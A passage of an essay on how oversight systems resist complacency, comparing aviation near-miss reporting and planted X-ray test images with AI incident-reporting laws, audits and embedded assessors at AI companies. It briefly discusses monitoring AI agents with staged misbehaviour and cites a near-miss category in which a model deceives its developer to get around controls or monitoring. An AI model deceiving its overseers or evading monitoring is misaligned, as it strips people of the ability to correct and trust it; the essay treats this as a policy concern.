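3. If the report came within ten days and the mistake was unintentional, the FAA normally waives the penalty for breaking a rule. Crimes and accidents are excluded.
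4. NASA sends out alerts about urgent hazards and puts the anonymous reports in a public database.

People have filed more than two million reports, so the aviation reporting system does get them to admit mistakes. Its effect on accidents is much harder to measure. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have improved too. Since reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean more danger or only more willingness to report.

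Recording near misses also achieves little if nobody acts on the records. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found 85 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter there had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration already had the data. Presumably these encounters had come to seem routine, a process known as the normalization of deviance.

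### Planted weapons

Airport X-ray screeners almost never see a real bomb, which makes bombs easy to miss. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured this effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that were a little like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

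Airports therefore use software that occasionally adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener spots the picture, the machine immediately shows that it was a test, and if she doesn't, the machine shows her what she missed. She sees threats far more often than she otherwise would, and her supervisor gets a record of how many she catches.

Laboratory evidence supports the method. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets afterwards, when they were rare. There is less evidence from working airports, and it is less encouraging. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got banned items past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although the screeners' X-ray machines already used planted images. Planted images could not have helped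 with some of those failures, such as a pat-down that missed a fake bomb taped to an investigator's back.

The method would suit people who supervise AI agents. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, so a company could regularly plant harmless imitations of such commands and tell users immediately whether they had caught them. It could test its own safety staff the same way, by adding records of staged misbehaviour to the logs they review. The tests might irritate users, who would also learn to spot the imitations if they all looked alike.

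### Reports, frameworks and audits for AI

American states have begun to require similar protections from AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

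| Measure | Where it interrupts complacency | Who can weaken it | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Officials learn of danger the public can't see, so perceived risk falls less | Companies that read the definitions narrowly, officials who don't act | Nobody has measured it |
| Published frameworks | A company can't quietly reduce its efforts | The company, which writes and revises its own | Nobody has measured it |
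| Yearly audits | An outsider checks that the effort continues | Auditors who want to keep a client | None before 2028 |
| Assessors inside companies | Outsiders see both the danger and the effort | The company, which grants access and can redact | Critical findings, but no proof of safer conduct |

Congress could also override all three state laws.

California's incident reporting covers fewer near misses than aviation's, which is meant to capture all of them. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or catastrophic harm to have happened already. The fourth covers a near miss only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack would count, since nobody was hurt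 and the models were taking a test at the time.

The incentives to report also differ. A pilot who reports a mistake gets some protection from punishment, while an AI company that reports an incident mostly creates trouble for itself. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, but that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law covers.

The frameworks are only as strict as the companies make them. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened some of their commitments in 2025 and 2026. SB 53 would not have stopped them, but it requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. That would give an investigator dated evidence that a company had loosened its standards, which outsiders have mostly lacked.

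Whether audits work may depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Measuring a chimney's emissions is easier than judging whether an AI company's safety tests are adequate, so a conflict of interest could be harder to detect in an AI audit.

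### Outsiders inside the companies

The outside assessors who started work in late 2026 can see much more than a regulator reading a company's reports. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic could veto METR's October review but can't veto these staff members' reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

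An assessor with this kind of access could see, as it happens, a test being shortened or a near miss being graded as minor. She can also do her job when the public isn't worried.

It is too early to know whether companies behave more safely as a result. Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR found that the company's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. Within days, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold, but it may have been about to say so anyway. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in a related assessment. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster, which may be a good reason, but readers can't check it.

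Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is less reassuring than the company may have intended. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. In his 2009 report, Beim found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. People who share an office with a company's staff can adopt their sense of what is normal. Bank examiners at least have legal authority, whereas the AI assessors are there because the companies agreed to it, and a company could decline to renew the arrangement.

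### What these measures cost

Mandates can make people angry enough to resist. Two American jurisdictions required the HPV vaccine for school but let parents opt out easily, and many did. Brewer and colleagues report that such laws can also reduce uptake of other adolescent vaccines, perhaps because parents get used to refusing. Brewer and colleagues also note an argument for requiring a vaccine only after most people accept it and gentler measures have been tried. AI companies are more used to regulation than parents are, but they can lobby against rules, and engineers will put only minimal effort into following a rule they think is pointless.

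Reporting can also become a formality. A company can file every form on time, publish a carefully worded framework and pass its audit without anyone asking whether the next model is dangerous. NASA held all the required reviews and signed each waiver before the Challenger launch. One safeguard is to judge a reporting system by the changes its reports lead to, such as a delayed release or a repaired monitor, rather than by the number of reports.

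Some rules stay in force after they are no longer needed. The United States had its last outbreak of smallpox in 1949 but kept vaccinating children routinely until 1972. Complications from the vaccine killed nine people in 1968 alone. The policy had some justification, because a traveller could still have brought the virus in, but for much of that time the vaccine was killing people in a country with no smallpox. AI rules could become outdated much faster. A test designed for 2026 models may be useless for 2028 models, and staff who have to keep running it will have less time for a better one.

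Legislators could require a review of each rule on a fixed date and leave the rule in force until somebody shows that the danger has gone or that another safeguard works better. Smallpox vaccination ended in roughly this way, although it took years longer than it should have. This approach would be safer than letting rules expire unless legislators renew them, because renewal during a quiet period again depends on people still being worried.
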